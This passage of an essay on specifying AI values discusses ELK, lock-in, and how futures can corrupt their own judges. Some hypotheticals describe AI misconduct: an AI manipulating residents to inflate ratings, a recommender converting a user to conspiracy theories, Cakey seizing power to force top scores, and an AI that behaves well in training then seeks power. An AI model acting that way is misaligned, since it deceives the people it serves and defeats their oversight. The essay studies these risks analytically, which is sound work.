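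One might hope that this is rare, because most effects of what people do seem to disappear over a long enough time. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) begins with the objection that the effects of trying to improve the future will "wash out". If mistakes washed out too, a bad link in a chain of delegates would not matter for long.

MacAskill thinks several developments could make effects last. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the essay, lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread space settlement, the first immortal beings, widespread design of new beings, and people's ability to modify themselves in lasting ways. He isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough within our lifetimes to make steering them very valuable.

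Some of these would affect the chain directly. Once people can modify themselves, a delegate who is certain she is right could remove her ability to change her mind. She would then choose successors who agreed with her, and they might do the same. Designing new beings could make cases like the company's ten million minds common.

Lock-in might also happen in stages. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. In his example, the leaders of a world government can entrench themselves for only ten years, but they might use that time to build a police force of loyal machines that would keep them in power for fifty. People who decided to wait out the first ten years would then have lost their chance to object.

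People who want to keep the big questions open may have to act early. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) hopes for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. He suggests that existential risk would be very low, many moral points of view could flourish, many futures would still be possible, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. His proposals for keeping options open include preventing autocracy, governing the use of space, slowing the rapid improvement of AI, and making commitments explicitly temporary. For example, a parliament could pass a law on digital minds that expires after ten years unless renewed.

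The forty planets show what an open option can be worth. Suppose the overseers think it equally likely that the alien reefs matter and that they don't. Seeding the planets cannot be undone. It would be worth 100 if the reefs matter and −100 if they don't, since people could have settled there instead. Leaving the planets for settlers counts as 0. If the overseers decide today, seeding has an expected value of

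0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

Suppose the overseers would learn the answer after ten years of thought, but would lose a tenth of the value at stake by waiting. They would then seed the planets only if the reefs mattered, so waiting has an expected value of 0.5 × 90, or 45.

This depends on whether the people who decide in ten years can use what they have learned. If delegates who have gone off course choose at random, their decisions are worth 0 on average. In the example where people correct errors, 91 per cent of chains are on course and waiting is worth about 41. If only 2.6 per cent are on course, waiting is worth about 1. If there is an even chance that somebody else will seed the planets during the delay, both values halve. Keeping an option open is most useful when people also protect their ability to choose well and their power to act on the choice.

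Some decisions have a deadline that no law or treaty can move. Suppose Ruth has an illness that will kill her within a year. She would like to wait ten years and think properly before deciding whether to go to the clinic. But the only Ruth who could exist in ten years is the copy, and it will exist only if she has already gone to the clinic. She could ask her brother to decide for her, but he would also have to decide within the year, and he would know no more than she does.

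## An advertisement and an atmosphere: futures that change the judge

Ruth's brother would be a poor person to ask if the clinic had spent the year trying to influence him. A chain of delegates has the same problem, because each delegate can trust the next only if nobody has tampered with the next one in the meantime. Christiano and colleagues discuss this problem, which they call subtle manipulation, in an appendix to their 2021 report. A woman who checks only that she will be fed and unhurt tomorrow may not notice that a clever acquaintance will talk her into something she would otherwise reject. In a stranger example from the appendix, she might catch a virus with hardly any symptoms that gradually changes her values.

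### Ten seconds of paperclips

In the appendix's main example, someone we'll call Irene watches a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist picked it for its effect on her. Five years later, Irene decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them.

Irene could question an honest AI about this and learn very little. It would tell her that the advertisement contained no lies, that nobody drugged or threatened her, and that somebody chose the advertisement to influence her, which is true of every advertisement she saw that year. If she asked why she came to love paperclips, it could truthfully answer that she thought about them a good deal and they grew on her. The rest of the explanation is about how a few pictures affected her brain, which people cannot follow and therefore treat as chance. She could not tell from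 such narrow answers whether somebody had planned that effect.

Her approval then misleads anyone who relies on it. Suppose the AI judges futures by what Irene will think of them after years of reflection. It correctly predicts that she will be delighted with a world full of paperclip factories, so it has no reason to warn her about the advertisement. But the advertisement will have caused her delight, so her delight is not evidence that watching it was good for her.

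A more ambitious reporter could tell Irene that something she would object to was influencing her. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods in their report could produce such a reporter. They rely instead on manipulation being rare unless someone arranges it. For example, most advertisements do not turn people into paperclip enthusiasts, so the marketer had to search for one that would.

Suppose Irene might have seen any of 1,000 advertisements. Beforehand, she has no idea how they would affect her and does not mind which one she sees. The AI predicts how each of the 1,000 possible Irenes would rate the world full of paperclip factories. The one who saw the marketer's choice gives it 100, and the other 999 think it a waste of steel and give it −10. The average is

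(999 × (−10) + 1 × 100) / 1,000 = −9.89

An AI that consulted only the Irene who will exist would use her rating of 100 and build the factories, but an AI that used the average would not. Using the average prevents this even if nobody understands how the advertisement works or knows that it was manipulative. It only requires that Irene reached a conclusion she probably would not have reached in other futures that looked just as good to her.

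Averaging can let one extreme rating decide the outcome. If the enthusiast gave the factories 20,000, the average would rise to about 10 and the AI would build them after all. Designers could prevent this by capping the ratings or counting votes, which would go 999 to 1 against the factories.

The weights cause more trouble, because the marketer was never going to pick at random. An AI that knows this might think it 99 per cent likely that Irene will see the paperclip advertisement. If it weights each Irene by her probability, the average is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−10), or 98.9. The remedy works only if the AI treats the advertisements as equally likely, though it knows they are not, and asks what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently.

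Christiano and colleagues accept that this may require something beyond honest answers. An AI that plans by comparing its own possible actions already predicts the effects of each, but it may not predict the effects of somebody else's possible actions. They hope an AI as capable as the marketer could do this, since the marketer must have predicted the effects of many advertisements to find this one. If the AI knows only that some such marketer exists, it would have to estimate the effects of the alternatives roughly. They describe the whole idea as their best guess and say it still needs a lot of work.

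### When most of the air is bad

The remedy depends on the unusual verdict being the corrupted one, but Christiano and colleagues give a case where the usual verdict is corrupted instead. People evolved to breathe a certain mixture of gases at a certain pressure. In their example, small changes to the mixture do no obvious harm but derange people so slowly that an observer looking in from today would not recognise what had gone wrong.

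Imagine that an AI is designing a sealed city and could fill it with any of 1,000 mixtures of air. All of them seem fine for the first few years. Ten of them, including ordinary air, really are fine. In the other 990, people gradually lose their judgment, and after forty years they want to close all the hospitals. They rate that plan 50, while the people breathing the ten good mixtures rate it −100. The average is

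(990 × 50 + 10 × (−100)) / 1,000 = 48.5

Following the procedure that protected Irene from the marketer would now mean closing the hospitals. In both cases a small minority disagrees with everyone else, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the minority has gone wrong or everyone else has.

Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the average as a presumption that a good enough argument can overturn. One such argument is that a particular situation is the most like the conditions people are adapted to, so their thinking is most likely to go well there. In the sealed city, this would mean giving more weight to the mixtures closest to ordinary air. If each of the ten good mixtures has weight *w* and each of the others has weight 1, the hospitals stay open only if

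10 × *w* × 100 > 990 × 50

so *w* has to be more than 49.5. Someone has to be confident enough in familiar air to count one person who breathes it as nearly fifty who don't.

Christiano and colleagues reject the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened if nobody had asked the AI to do anything. A hostile marketer may already be at work in that future. The default can also be bad without any enemy, and people who choose it because it is familiar choose its harms too. For much of the twentieth century, ordinary city air contained lead from petrol, and lead damages children's brains. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, while the lead industry's medical experts called such levels normal.

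So somebody has to decide which familiar conditions to keep. For air, physiologists can make most of these decisions by testing people's memory and arithmetic, and an honest AI could do this even better. But suppose one mixture of gases leaves memory and arithmetic intact and makes people care much less about animals. The AI can report that change, but people have to decide whether it is a sign of impairment.

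The conditions people think and argue in are harder still. People lived in small bands without writing for most of their history, and a rule that favoured those conditions would count against books, universities and most of the moral arguments people now value. The overseers need some opinion about what good thinking depends on to say that a library is a harmless departure from those conditions and the paperclip advertisement a harmful one.

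Christiano and colleagues expect that fairly crude reasoning will be enough at first, provided people change their surroundings slowly. An AI could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AIs to introduce them gradually. They see this as a general problem for a society with fast-changing technology, and not really part of aligning an AI. That division of work seems reasonable, but it still puts the overseers' view of good thinking into the procedure meant to find out what they would think.

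### Judges from somewhere else

The AI itself may have a motive to change the judge. Suppose its task is to earn enough money for a town to build a hospital, and the residents will rate the result. Five years of hard work would get a rating of 70. The AI could instead spend a few weeks making the residents so easy to please that they would give a rating of 95 without a hospital.

To remove this motive, Christiano and colleagues would have each future judged by people outside it. These judges would ask the present AI what happens there, just as the owner of the SmartVault asks about a plan. If they give the town with the hospital a 70 and the contented town without a hospital a 20, the AI gains nothing by manipulating the residents. The judges should probably come from neither town, since an AI could otherwise help one town by making its people despise the other. Christiano and colleagues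 note that their idea is a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018.

The drawback is that the outsiders may not share the residents' values. In the nineteenth century, so many people on parts of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, were deaf that their hearing neighbours learned to sign. A visitor from Boston, not knowing what a deaf islander knew about that life, might have rated it far lower than the islander did. But if outsiders defer whenever the residents are contented, the AI can again win approval for a future by making its residents contented.

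Honest answers would help the outsiders, who could ask how the residents came to feel as they do. On the island, nobody had set out to produce contentment. In an unfamiliar future the history may be less clear, and the outsiders would have to decide how much of the residents' satisfaction reflected knowledge. Christiano and colleagues list the difference in values as one of several serious complications, though they think the basic idea can probably work.

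### How well AI persuades people

No known advertisement could do to anyone what the marketer's did to Irene, but there is good evidence about shorter, more ordinary persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

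In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

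| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for a £1,000 prize. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In one analysis, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

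The fourth experiment tested actions. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift to 21.3 pence above the control group's, and the canvassers increased it to 6.6 pence above.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the speed and length of a human debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. This is further evidence that an adviser can persuade without saying anything false.

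These results don't show that AI can permanently change what people value. The conversations were about policies, and their effects mostly faded, whereas the marketer's advertisement would need an effect that grew for five years. In September 2026, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the first.

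These findings are only partly reassuring. Most participants had several conversations, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different policy. Many people now talk to AI every day, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated persuasion on one subject would build up. The AIs were also trying to change people's minds immediately, and nobody had searched for messages that would work years later. The average could also easily hide a few dramatic conversions, since it would rise by only 0.1 points if one person in a thousand moved by the full 100. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, agrees that one brief interaction rarely changes behaviour for long, but points out that it can affect whether people adopt and trust a machine, which may be hard to undo.

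### Whose ratings should count?

An AI does not need to intend any of this, because training can reward it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal account of how. They start from a standard model in which an AI takes actions *a* that move the world from one state *s* to the next. They then add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both:

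T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

The person's rating of the same event, R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), can therefore depend on her θ. If no course of action is rated best under every θ she could end up with, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to choose which θ's ratings count.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at 100. Suppose the AI tries to maximise the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time, and doing nothing counts as 0. Showing him conspiracy theories three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same incentive.

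They compare eight ways of choosing whose ratings count:

| Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The AI may do anything that leaves him pleased |
| The person at the start | He can never legitimately change his mind |
| The person he would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help him become wiser than that |
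| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves his development unchanged | The AI can often do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | The AI offers clickbait that he soon regrets |
| One version of him that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | The AI can often do nothing at all |

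An AI can be led to change a person even when it goes by the ratings he gave at the start. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

The last rule in the table would not have saved Irene, although it seems the safest. If the AI does nothing, she sees the marketer's advertisement. Irene could become someone who loves paperclips, and the rule lets that possible Irene veto blocking the advertisement, because blocking it would make things worse by her standards.

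Carroll and colleagues point out that the story matters as well as the numbers. A boy who hates piano lessons until he can play could give exactly the same ratings as Bob does with the conspiracy theories, but most people would be glad that somebody made the boy practise. They conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right standard from the formal structure alone.

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this model. It proposes that designers regulate how an AI affects the development of people's preferences, including by limiting its influence relative to a baseline suited to a person's culture and stage of life. It also reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. On that evidence, even an AI that only gives honest answers will have some effect on what its users want. Choosing something changes people's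 preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain, as most people's preferences about alien reefs would be.

### Could moral growth pass the same tests?

In 1785, Thomas Clarkson was preparing for a career in the Church when he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. By his own account he only wanted the prize, which he won, but what he had read horrified him and he spent most of his life campaigning against slavery. The vice-chancellor, Peter Peckard, who already opposed the slave trade, had set the question.

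Suppose Peckard could have set any of 1,000 questions, and Clarkson did not mind which. Suppose also that with 999 of them, Clarkson becomes a country clergyman who seldom thinks about slaves. Averaging over the possible Clarksons would then dismiss the abolitionist, just as it dismissed the paperclip enthusiast. In both cases, someone hoped to influence another person by choosing what they would see, and that person formed a conviction they would probably not have had otherwise.

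An AI could predict what would happen if the other 999 Clarksons read the same testimony. Perhaps most would become abolitionists, which would suggest that they had lacked only the information. But if the other 999 Irenes saw the marketer's advertisement, most might come to love paperclips. A good argument and a powerful trick can both change nearly everyone's mind, so the difference has to be in how they change it.

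*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about exposing manipulation by language models, distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that people consciously evaluate, from manipulation, which often works covertly and avoids their scrutiny. The two cases fit this distinction well. Clarkson could say what had changed his mind, and he could have learned all about Peckard's motives without thinking any better of slavery. Irene might lose her enthusiasm if someone could fully explain the advertisement to her.

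The distinction applies less clearly to the AI that made 37 claims in 14 minutes. Everything it wrote was there for people to evaluate, but Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether people had weighed the claims or had taken their number as a sign of a strong case.

*Responsible Personalisation* defines manipulation as steering people mainly for the system's or designer's ends instead of the user's "reflective interests". *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a gradual version, "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. Applying either idea to Irene requires knowing what she really wants on reflection, and after five years of reflection she says she wants paperclips.

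Telling growth from manipulation therefore seems to require some prior view of what good reflection is. A modest view may be enough for the clearest cases. Nearly everyone would distrust a conviction that a person would give up on learning where it came from, and an honest AI could identify many such convictions.

But the same view cannot require that people weigh reasons for everything they come to value. Irene's parents taught her to share her toys long before she could weigh reasons for it. They chose their lessons carefully, and she now approves of those lessons partly because they worked. Most people would call that a good upbringing. She also approves of the advertisement, so her approval cannot explain the difference between the two.

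## How much of the value-specification problem is left

Honest answers leave people much more to decide about Irene's advertisement than about a faked town. The table compares these cases with some of the others, assuming that every factual answer is honest.

| Case | What honest answers settle | What people still have to judge | Can it wait? | What goes wrong if they judge badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
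| Faked town | Whether the people in it are real and unharmed | Almost nothing, since hardly anyone wants the fake | There is nothing to put off | They approve a disaster |
| Cure for motor neurone disease | Whether the man is alive and dancing because he wants to | Whether machines may take over a man's nerves | For a year or two, until he dies | He dies needlessly, or they approve a puppet |
| London's miasma | How many people each plan would kill | What they wanted to be rid of, smells or deaths | Not during an epidemic | The houses smell better and cholera spreads |
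| Alien reefs | How a reef lives, down to the molecules | Whether its life matters, and how much | Yes, unless someone else seeds the planets | They waste forty planets, or keep forty seas lifeless |
| Ruth's clinic | What happens to her body and what the copy will say | Whether she survives, and whether that is what matters | Yes, unless she is dying | She dies for nothing, or gives up two thousand years |
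| Future full of reunions | How long the families spend apart | How far the reunions make up for those years | Partly, if they can reverse the choice | Families lose decades together |
| Ten million new minds | What the computers do and what the minds ask for | Whether the minds matter, and whether to pause them | Only by pausing them, which is already a choice | They allow mass suffering, or commit mass killing |
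| Irene's advertisement | That it told no lies and that someone chose it to influence her | Which changes of mind count as growth | No, because it changes the later judge | Her later judgments go wrong too |

Some of the hardest judgments are less urgent than easier ones. People might argue about the reefs for centuries, but decisions about the planets can probably be delayed that long. The man with motor neurone disease needs a decision soon. Mistakes about influence are unusually dangerous because they affect the people who would otherwise correct the other mistakes.

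Whether these judgments cover the whole problem of specifying an AI's values depends on what its designers are trying to specify.

### Three tasks with the same name

Suppose a couple writing a will must leave instructions for whoever would raise their six-year-old daughter, Ada. They could ask the guardian to feed her, send her to school and keep her from harm. They could try to rank every life she might be leading at forty. Or they could say how she should find out what sort of life is good, perhaps by meeting many kinds of people and choosing for herself at eighteen.

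Designers might want an AI to keep people safe for now, to rank all possible futures, or to follow a process that would discover which futures are good. People use "value specification" for all of these tasks.

Honest answers are most of what people need to stay safe. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, AIs are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and people can't tell whether it will make tiny drones to kill everyone. If it will, a true answer about what it makes is enough for people to reject it, without a moral theory.

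A small part of the value-specification problem remains even here. Ada would be safest if her guardian never let her climb a tree. An honest AI could tell him her chance of breaking an arm, but he would still have to decide whether climbing was worth the risk. The cure and the ten million minds raise much harder questions of this kind, though most of what keeps people safe day to day does not.

Ranking all possible futures leaves nearly everything to judgment. Armstrong's twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures. Someone who sorts *n* futures by comparing two at a time may need at least this many comparisons:

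log₂(*n*!) ≈ *n* × (log₂ *n* − 1.44) ≈ 790 million

A person comparing roughly 800 million pairs of futures, at ten seconds each and without sleep, would need about 250 years. An honest AI could describe both futures in every pair perfectly, but the comparisons would still have to be made. It could make them by predicting which future a person would prefer, though the ranking would then contain that person's errors of judgment.

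People can't value the clinic separately from the decision whether to keep paying for its computers. If each decision instead added a fixed amount of value regardless of the others, twenty-five numbers would be enough to rank every future.

People disagree about how much of the task of defining a process remains. A chain of delegates seems to need only a sensible choice of whom to trust tomorrow. But Carlsmith argued that in idealised reflection, the choice of process largely determines the answer. If the same is true here, choosing the process means making many of the judgments it was supposed to postpone. He has also suggested that an honest AI could tell people nearly everything about their reflective values by predicting what they would conclude under many different conditions. They would still have to choose which of those conclusions to follow.

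### Cakey

Christiano and colleagues thought that ELK contained much of the difficulty of their whole plan for aligning AI. They explain the plan with an AI called Cakey. Suppose the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and score each one from 1 to 10 for how delicious it is. Cakey eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever.

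They want to have Cakey's skills without building Cakey, and they sketch four steps:

1. Developers search for instructions that would let people with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
2. The most useful instructions may be something like "run this physics simulation", which nobody can interpret. A solution to ELK would translate the simulation into things people care about, such as whether someone is alive.
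3. The assisted people score predicted futures. They favour futures that keep people safe, preserve options and let later people decide what to aim for.
4. Developers train a new AI to seek futures with high scores.

Christiano and colleagues believe much of the difficulty is in the second step. They think the scoring in the third step would require only "very mundane and unambiguous facts". But they list subjects that research on ELK leaves aside, including "the complexity or incoherence of human values", the design of a philosophically competent reasoner, and even the definition of honesty.

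These claims are compatible if the people doing the scoring only have to protect everyone and pass on the harder questions. The list also partly reflects a choice about what to work on first. Christiano and colleagues expect some of the omitted problems to come up during work on ELK, and think people will understand them better once they have a concrete case that needs a solution.

Their claim is about how hard it would be to carry out a plan they call rough and expect to change, not about how many moral questions would be left. An interpreter might do most of the labor at a peace conference without deciding where the border should go. If the people in the third step had to score a future with ten million new minds in it, mundane facts would no longer be enough.

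### Whether the answers would stay honest

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a different reason to doubt that ELK would solve most of the problem. In his July 2022 post *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he argues that most research ignores what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but the good behaviour it learned in training does not.

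He discusses ELK in an invented conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a real researcher, and warns that he may be getting Greenblatt's views wrong. The imaginary Greenblatt would train a reporter alongside the AI, so that developers could use it to detect when the AI first began to consider deception and then train the deception away.

Soares objects that an AI may gain abilities from something other than training. Humans acquired most of their technology through culture, while their genes hardly changed. If an AI improved in a similar way, developers might not be able to correct it quickly by adjusting its training.

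He also expects the AI to develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. Suppose someone had scanned mammals' brains throughout evolution and learned to decode what the animals saw. The scans would suddenly become much less informative when one species invented language and started doing topology. A reporter that could still interpret the AI after such a change would probably have to be extremely capable, and developers would then need a way to keep the reporter honest.

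These objections concern the reliability of the answers, so they would apply even if people knew exactly how to judge every future. Soares illustrates this with another invented conversation, in which a researcher suggests that people with the "One True Objective Function" could simply train an AI on it until the AI was both capable and good. Soares replies that many of the AI's abilities would still come from elsewhere, and that those abilities wouldn't make it behave any better.

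Values do enter his argument when he discusses truthful AI. He points out that truth is harder to define than diamond, because someone has to decide which translations of the AI's concepts are manipulative and what an honest speaker may leave out. If an AI had told someone in 1940 that a patient was dead, without mentioning that the patient's heart was still beating, it would have omitted something most people would want to know. So designers have to make some value judgments before they can call an AI honest. Narrow elicitation avoids many of these judgments by keeping to unambiguous questions, which ambitious elicitation can't do.

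Christiano replied in the comments that the argument was too vague to help him. ARC's approach is to describe a particular way an AI might think and then look for a case where the reporter fails. He considered four ways in which an AI might gain abilities that its developers had not directly trained:

- It might search internally for plans that work.
- Patterns of activity inside it might compete, so that those best at gaining influence take over.
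- It might work out how to think better.
- It might design new algorithms with dangers of their own.

Christiano thought some of these were real problems but none was fatal to ARC's approach. He argued that if an already aligned AI invented a risky new way of thinking, it would also see the risk as a problem and try to solve it. He would treat such an AI much as he treats future people, by trying to leave it in a good position to deal with its own problems.

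He took Soares's point about the reporter failing to keep up with the AI's new concepts to mean only that ELK might be unsolvable. ARC wants a method that keeps the reporter good through each small step of training, so if the reporter failed to keep up, ARC would not have solved ELK.

Another commenter objected that stating the problem concretely might itself be the hard part, in which case ARC's approach would miss it. Christiano answered that people usually come to understand a deeper problem by studying particular failures. He was willing to believe in a difficulty that nobody could yet illustrate, but wanted a better argument for it.

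He seems right that Soares gives too little detail for anyone to check whether a given reporter would fail. But that isn't much evidence that the reporter would succeed, and ARC still has no worst-case solution. If Soares is right, people may lose the honest answers in the table just as AI becomes able to create futures that people can't judge without those answers.

### Honest AIs that are bad at philosophy

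Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, worries that people will deploy powerful AI without noticing which problems remain. His *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and governments can understand it. They are unlikely to allow an AI's release while a legible problem looks unsolved, but they may release an AI with an "illegible" problem, which is obscure or in a common blind spot.

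For example, an airline would soon notice if its AI insulted passengers, but it would be much less likely to notice if the AI reasoned badly about which beings are conscious.

Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists problems he had spent years trying to explain. One is that AIs need to be good at philosophy, both to help with safety research and to avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes after people build AGI. Honesty doesn't guarantee this, because an AI that had reached a foolish conclusion about the reefs could report it honestly.

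Testing an AI's philosophy is also difficult. If the philosophers who mark its answers make mistakes, an AI that copies their opinions will outscore one that is always right, just as the human simulator does when the labels contain errors. It is hard to think of an experiment that would expose the markers' mistakes in ethics, as one might eventually do in chemistry.

Dai has a similar worry. In the discussion of *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a commenter was unsure whether AIs could be made better at philosophy relative to their other abilities, since philosophy requires general skills such as precise reasoning. Dai agreed there was a major risk that this couldn't be done, and added that people might not manage it in time, or might make an AI that only seemed better at philosophy and trust it too much.

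His preferred plan is therefore to pause or stop AI development, with better AI philosophy as part of the backup plan. He thinks people will have to solve the problem eventually, but would rather they wait until they are smarter on average and know more about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works. Like the Cakey plan, the earlier proposal of iterated distillation and amplification relies on people with AI assistants, who in that proposal help to train better assistants. He raised problems with it and is unconvinced by Christiano's answers.

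A pause would do harm, including to anyone a new treatment might have saved. It could also last indefinitely if people waited for a complete solution to metaphilosophy, because nobody knows what one would look like. Dai's argument is stronger if people wait only until they have some reliable way to tell good philosophical reasoning from persuasive nonsense.

Much depends on whether AIs will learn philosophy more slowly than other things. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether AIs' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, AIs could make new kinds of mind possible well before they can give good advice about whether to create them.

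### Solving only the next part

Carlsmith, who works on Claude's values at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people can leave more of these questions until later. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), he says people will have solved the problem when they have built superintelligent AI agents and can get the main benefits from them without a "loss of control". He uses "loss of control" to mean that AIs seeking power in ways their users and designers never intended have become the dominant actors on Earth.

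This definition doesn't require an AI to share the values people would have after ideal reflection. Carlsmith describes the argument that an AI must share them, because a superintelligent AI with long-term goals would be impossible to restrain or correct and so would pursue those goals to an extreme. On this argument, even a small error in its goals could make the future worthless.

He doesn't take any of this for granted. People may be able to limit what the AI can do or keep the ability to correct it and shut it down. The AI might have firm rules, such as not lying, alongside its long-term goals. He also doubts that human values are so fragile that a slightly wrong starting point would ruin everything. If people can keep correcting an AI, they don't need to give it a final ranking of futures.

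Carlsmith writes that "it is not for us to solve the whole future". He wants people to get safe help from AI with the next decisions, including the philosophical ones, while continuing to understand and influence what happens. He had argued in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI with somewhat alien motives could still follow instructions safely.

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) considers which philosophical questions can't wait. AIs will have to apply concepts such as honesty to situations people have never encountered, and he wants them to do this in ways people would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to do it.

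He points out that people constantly make philosophical mistakes and usually survive them. He also suggests that unclear cases often matter less. For example, it may be unclear whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive, but the features that make it unclear may also mean the pattern has less of what people value in living things.

This is plausible for the pattern but less so for some other cases. Ruth's copy is an unclear case partly because it runs on a computer, which may have nothing to do with how much its life is worth. Carlsmith accepts that some unclear cases could have very high stakes.

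His main example is manipulation. A very capable AI could predict and influence people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser can. It would often have to decide whether a particular way of influencing someone was acceptable, and it might not be able to ask, because the case was too complicated to explain or there was no time. Asking could also influence the answer. If the AI knows that Ruth will approve of a description of the clinic under one wording of the question and disapprove under another, it can't learn what she thinks without first choosing a wording.

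Carlsmith would leave many other difficult questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until people have safe AIs to help with them. But the AIs that help may already be able to manipulate the people they work with. He therefore thinks manipulation is more urgent, and that an AI may need an especially human-like understanding of it.

Carlsmith expects that superintelligent AIs will know how people would extend their own concepts, so he is more worried about whether AIs will use that knowledge. Dai is less confident that the ability will come in time. Carlsmith agrees that the timing could matter, and that philosophy is especially hard to check because it gets so little feedback from experience. They mainly disagree about whether to stop and work on this first or to do the work with help from increasingly capable AIs.

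Carlsmith makes a good case that nobody needs to rank all possible futures before building a useful AI. Earlier generations never had such a ranking either. His exception for manipulation is harder to reconcile with ARC's hope that mundane facts are enough. People who rule out certain kinds of influence have already chosen part of how they will find out what is good. That choice requires more than mundane facts such as who is alive and well, though far less than a complete theory of value.

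### An unwilling AI and a dictator

An AI might know exactly what people value and still aim for something else. Soares compares this to people who use birth control even though they fully understand that evolution selected humans for having descendants.

Christiano and colleagues accept that the last step of the Cakey plan could produce an AI that behaves well in training and seeks power afterwards. They hope that techniques for ELK would help, because in both cases developers want training to favour an honest system over a dishonest one that scores equally well. An honest reporter could also warn people about the AI's intentions, but they would still have to stop the AI from carrying out harmful ones.

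People may also disagree about whose values an AI should serve. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a dictator puts an AI in command of his army and the AI invades another country. The AI hasn't gone rogue if the dictator intended this. Honest answers would not prevent the war, because the dictator and the people across the border could agree about how many would die and still disagree about whether to invade.

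Carlsmith compares asking whose version of philosophy an AI should follow with asking whom it should be aligned to, and takes no strong position on either. A commenter on Dai's list doubted that argument would decide the question. Even if someone solved the foundations of ethics and gave AI companies the answer, the commenter wrote, markets would push them to ignore it. Dai was also very worried about this, but he thought we can't yet know how many human conflicts are really mistakes, because that depends on whether everyone's values would eventually converge.

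The AIs might also have a claim to be heard. Carlsmith thinks their interests could well matter morally. If so, almost every method he discusses for controlling them raises serious ethical questions, since it could mean making a vast number of them work for people without pay or rights. He has mostly put these questions off because losing control of AI seems more urgent and harder to reverse, but he writes that the delay "sits uneasy".
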